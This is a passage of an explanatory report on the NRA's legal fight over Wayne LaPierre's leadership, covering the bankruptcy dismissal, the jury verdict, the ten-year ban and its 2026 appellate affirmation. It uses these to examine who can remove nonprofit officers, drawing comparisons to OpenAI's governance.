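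In January 2021 the board approved a new employment agreement for LaPierre. According to objections summarised by the law firm King & Spalding, he relied on it to put the NRA into bankruptcy in Texas without the board's approval. Phillip Journey, a Kansas judge who had recently joined the board, told the bankruptcy court that the directors had never heard about the filing or the new subsidiary that allowed the NRA to file in Texas. Credit Slips' *NRA Examiner Motion* (2021) points out that the petition attached an authorisation from a special litigation committee but none from the board.

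Judge Harlin Hale dismissed the NRA's bankruptcy case in May 2021. He found that the NRA was "in its strongest financial condition in years" and had filed to escape New York's regulator, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Boing Boing's *Judge dismisses NRA's "bad faith" bankruptcy* (2021) quotes him calling it "nothing less than shocking" that LaPierre had kept most of the board, the chief financial officer and the general counsel out of the decision. By James's account, the attempt cost the NRA tens of millions of dollars. LaPierre kept his job for more than two and a half years after the ruling.

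During the bankruptcy, four NRA members asked for an official committee to represent them. The Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog objected that members don't have the same status as equity holders, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *NRA Members Aren't Entitled to a Committee, Bankruptcy Watchdog Says*. NRA members could vote, but unlike stockholders, they had no claim to whatever was left after the organization paid its debts, and so no comparable financial interest to defend in court.

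### The verdict and the ten-year ban

LaPierre announced his retirement just before the trial in January 2024, as Norwood News reports. In February the jury found that his breaches of duty had cost the NRA $5.4 million. He had already repaid about $1.05 million, so he owed about $4.35 million. The judge added interest at 9% a year and ordered the former treasurer, Wilson Phillips, to pay $2 million, according to Insurance Journal (2024). The jury also found cause to remove LaPierre, but he had already resigned.

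The NRA defeated James's claim for dissolution, according to *NRA Prevails Over NYAG's Bid for Dissolution, Compliance Monitor* by Brewer, its law firm. In July 2024 Judge Joel Cohen barred LaPierre from the leadership for ten years, rather than permanently as James wanted, and refused her request for an independent monitor, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge temporarily bars LaPierre from NRA leadership*.

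Cohen did want to end the control that LaPierre's allies had over the association. He told the two sides to discuss easier access to the ballot and a smaller board (Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Judge lets NRA keep its independence but pushes for reforms*). His final judgment in December 2024 imposed 13 reforms and rejected seven others. The full board now elects the audit committee, so a president can no longer fill it with allies. The NRA also had to change its board elections and hire a compliance consultant approved by the court (ABA Journal's *NRA must hire court-approved compliance consultant*). It must tell members each year what its leaders spend on first-class travel, according to The Trace (2024).

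LaPierre appealed, but on 2 June 2026 five judges of the New York Appellate Division, First Department, unanimously upheld the repayment and the ban (*People of the State of New York v. National Rifle Association*, 2026). They held that his resignation did not rule out a ban, because a defendant who stops voluntarily "is free to return to his old ways". LaPierre had said he did not intend to return, but had implied that he would if his health improved. He can still belong to the NRA, speak in public and help with fundraising.

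The judges also upheld a requirement that the court approve any settlement between LaPierre and the NRA over the debt, citing his decades of control over the association. Without that requirement, a friendly board could have forgiven most of what he owed.

LaPierre was 76 when he lost, according to Courthouse News, so the ban will last until he is about 85. His lawyer said he would appeal again and expected New York's highest court or the US Supreme Court to throw out the claims (Insurance Journal (2026)). Neither court appears to have ruled.

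### Who can go to court when there are no stockholders

New York law lets a nonprofit's board remove an officer with or without cause, as OpenAI's 2016 bylaws did. If the board won't act, the attorney general can ask a court to remove an officer for cause and bar that person from returning. A single director can sue an officer on the nonprofit's behalf over wasted assets, but has to find the evidence and a lawyer. Members can bring a similar suit if 5% of them join, or about 275,000 people at the NRA.

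The attorney general was therefore the only outsider with a realistic chance of removing LaPierre, and it took her three and a half years to get a verdict. She also had to prove misconduct, whereas a board can dismiss a chief executive just for losing its trust. James had invoices and expense claims as evidence, but a chief executive who misled directors about the safety of an AI model might leave much less.

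A chief executive can also accuse an elected official of acting for political reasons. LaPierre argued that James had sued to punish him for his speech. The appeal judges rejected this argument because reports of wrongdoing at the NRA had appeared before her investigation began and the investigation had found ample evidence.

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in California, and neither state has quite the same remedy as New York, where the attorney general can seek an officer's removal. Delaware's corporation statute has no such provision, and its narrow rule on removal by a court covers only directors. Delaware's attorney general would have to rely on her general authority over charities and on the commitments OpenAI made in 2025.

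California's attorney general can sue to remove a director of a California charity for dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of duty. But courts normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes over board seats, so this rule may not cover the directors of OpenAI, a Delaware corporation. California would then have to rely on much the same powers as Delaware.

Even New York's law might not be enough to remove Altman as chief executive, because he holds that job at the company, not the nonprofit.

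Several attorneys general can supervise the same group of charities, as they do with OpenAI. The D.C. Attorney General brought a separate case against the NRA Foundation, an affiliated charity that had given the NRA grants and loans when the NRA was short of money. Their settlement required the foundation to form an audit committee, train its directors every year and adopt a new conflict-of-interest policy.

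### How typical LaPierre was

The NRA is one case, and it became famous partly because it went so badly. A charity whose board quietly replaces a poor leader after two years seldom ends up in court. Taylor, and separately Jenter and Lewellen, estimated dismissal rates for companies with stockholders, but comparable figures for nonprofits are hard to find. American nonprofits must report their officers' pay in their annual tax returns, but not why an officer left. It is therefore unclear whether nonprofit boards generally dismiss chief executives less often than company boards do.

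AI labs also involve far more money than the NRA, which attracts investors and reporters who would probably notice a failing chief executive sooner. The NRA had about $199 million in assets at the end of 2019, while the OpenAI Foundation's stake in its company is worth roughly a thousand times as much. The NRA's unrestricted net assets fell by $63 million between 2015 and 2018, but it had no investors to demand an explanation. Investors don't always help a board, however. In 2023, Microsoft offered Sam Altman a job after OpenAI's board fired him.

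The NRA's employees had no equity to protect, and no rival was offering to hire them all. If the board had dismissed LaPierre in 2019, the association would have kept its name, its members and its lobbying operation, so the dismissal would probably have lasted. His opponents' difficulty was finding 39 directors willing to vote him out. Altman's opponents needed only four votes to dismiss him, but they could not keep him out once the staff threatened to leave.
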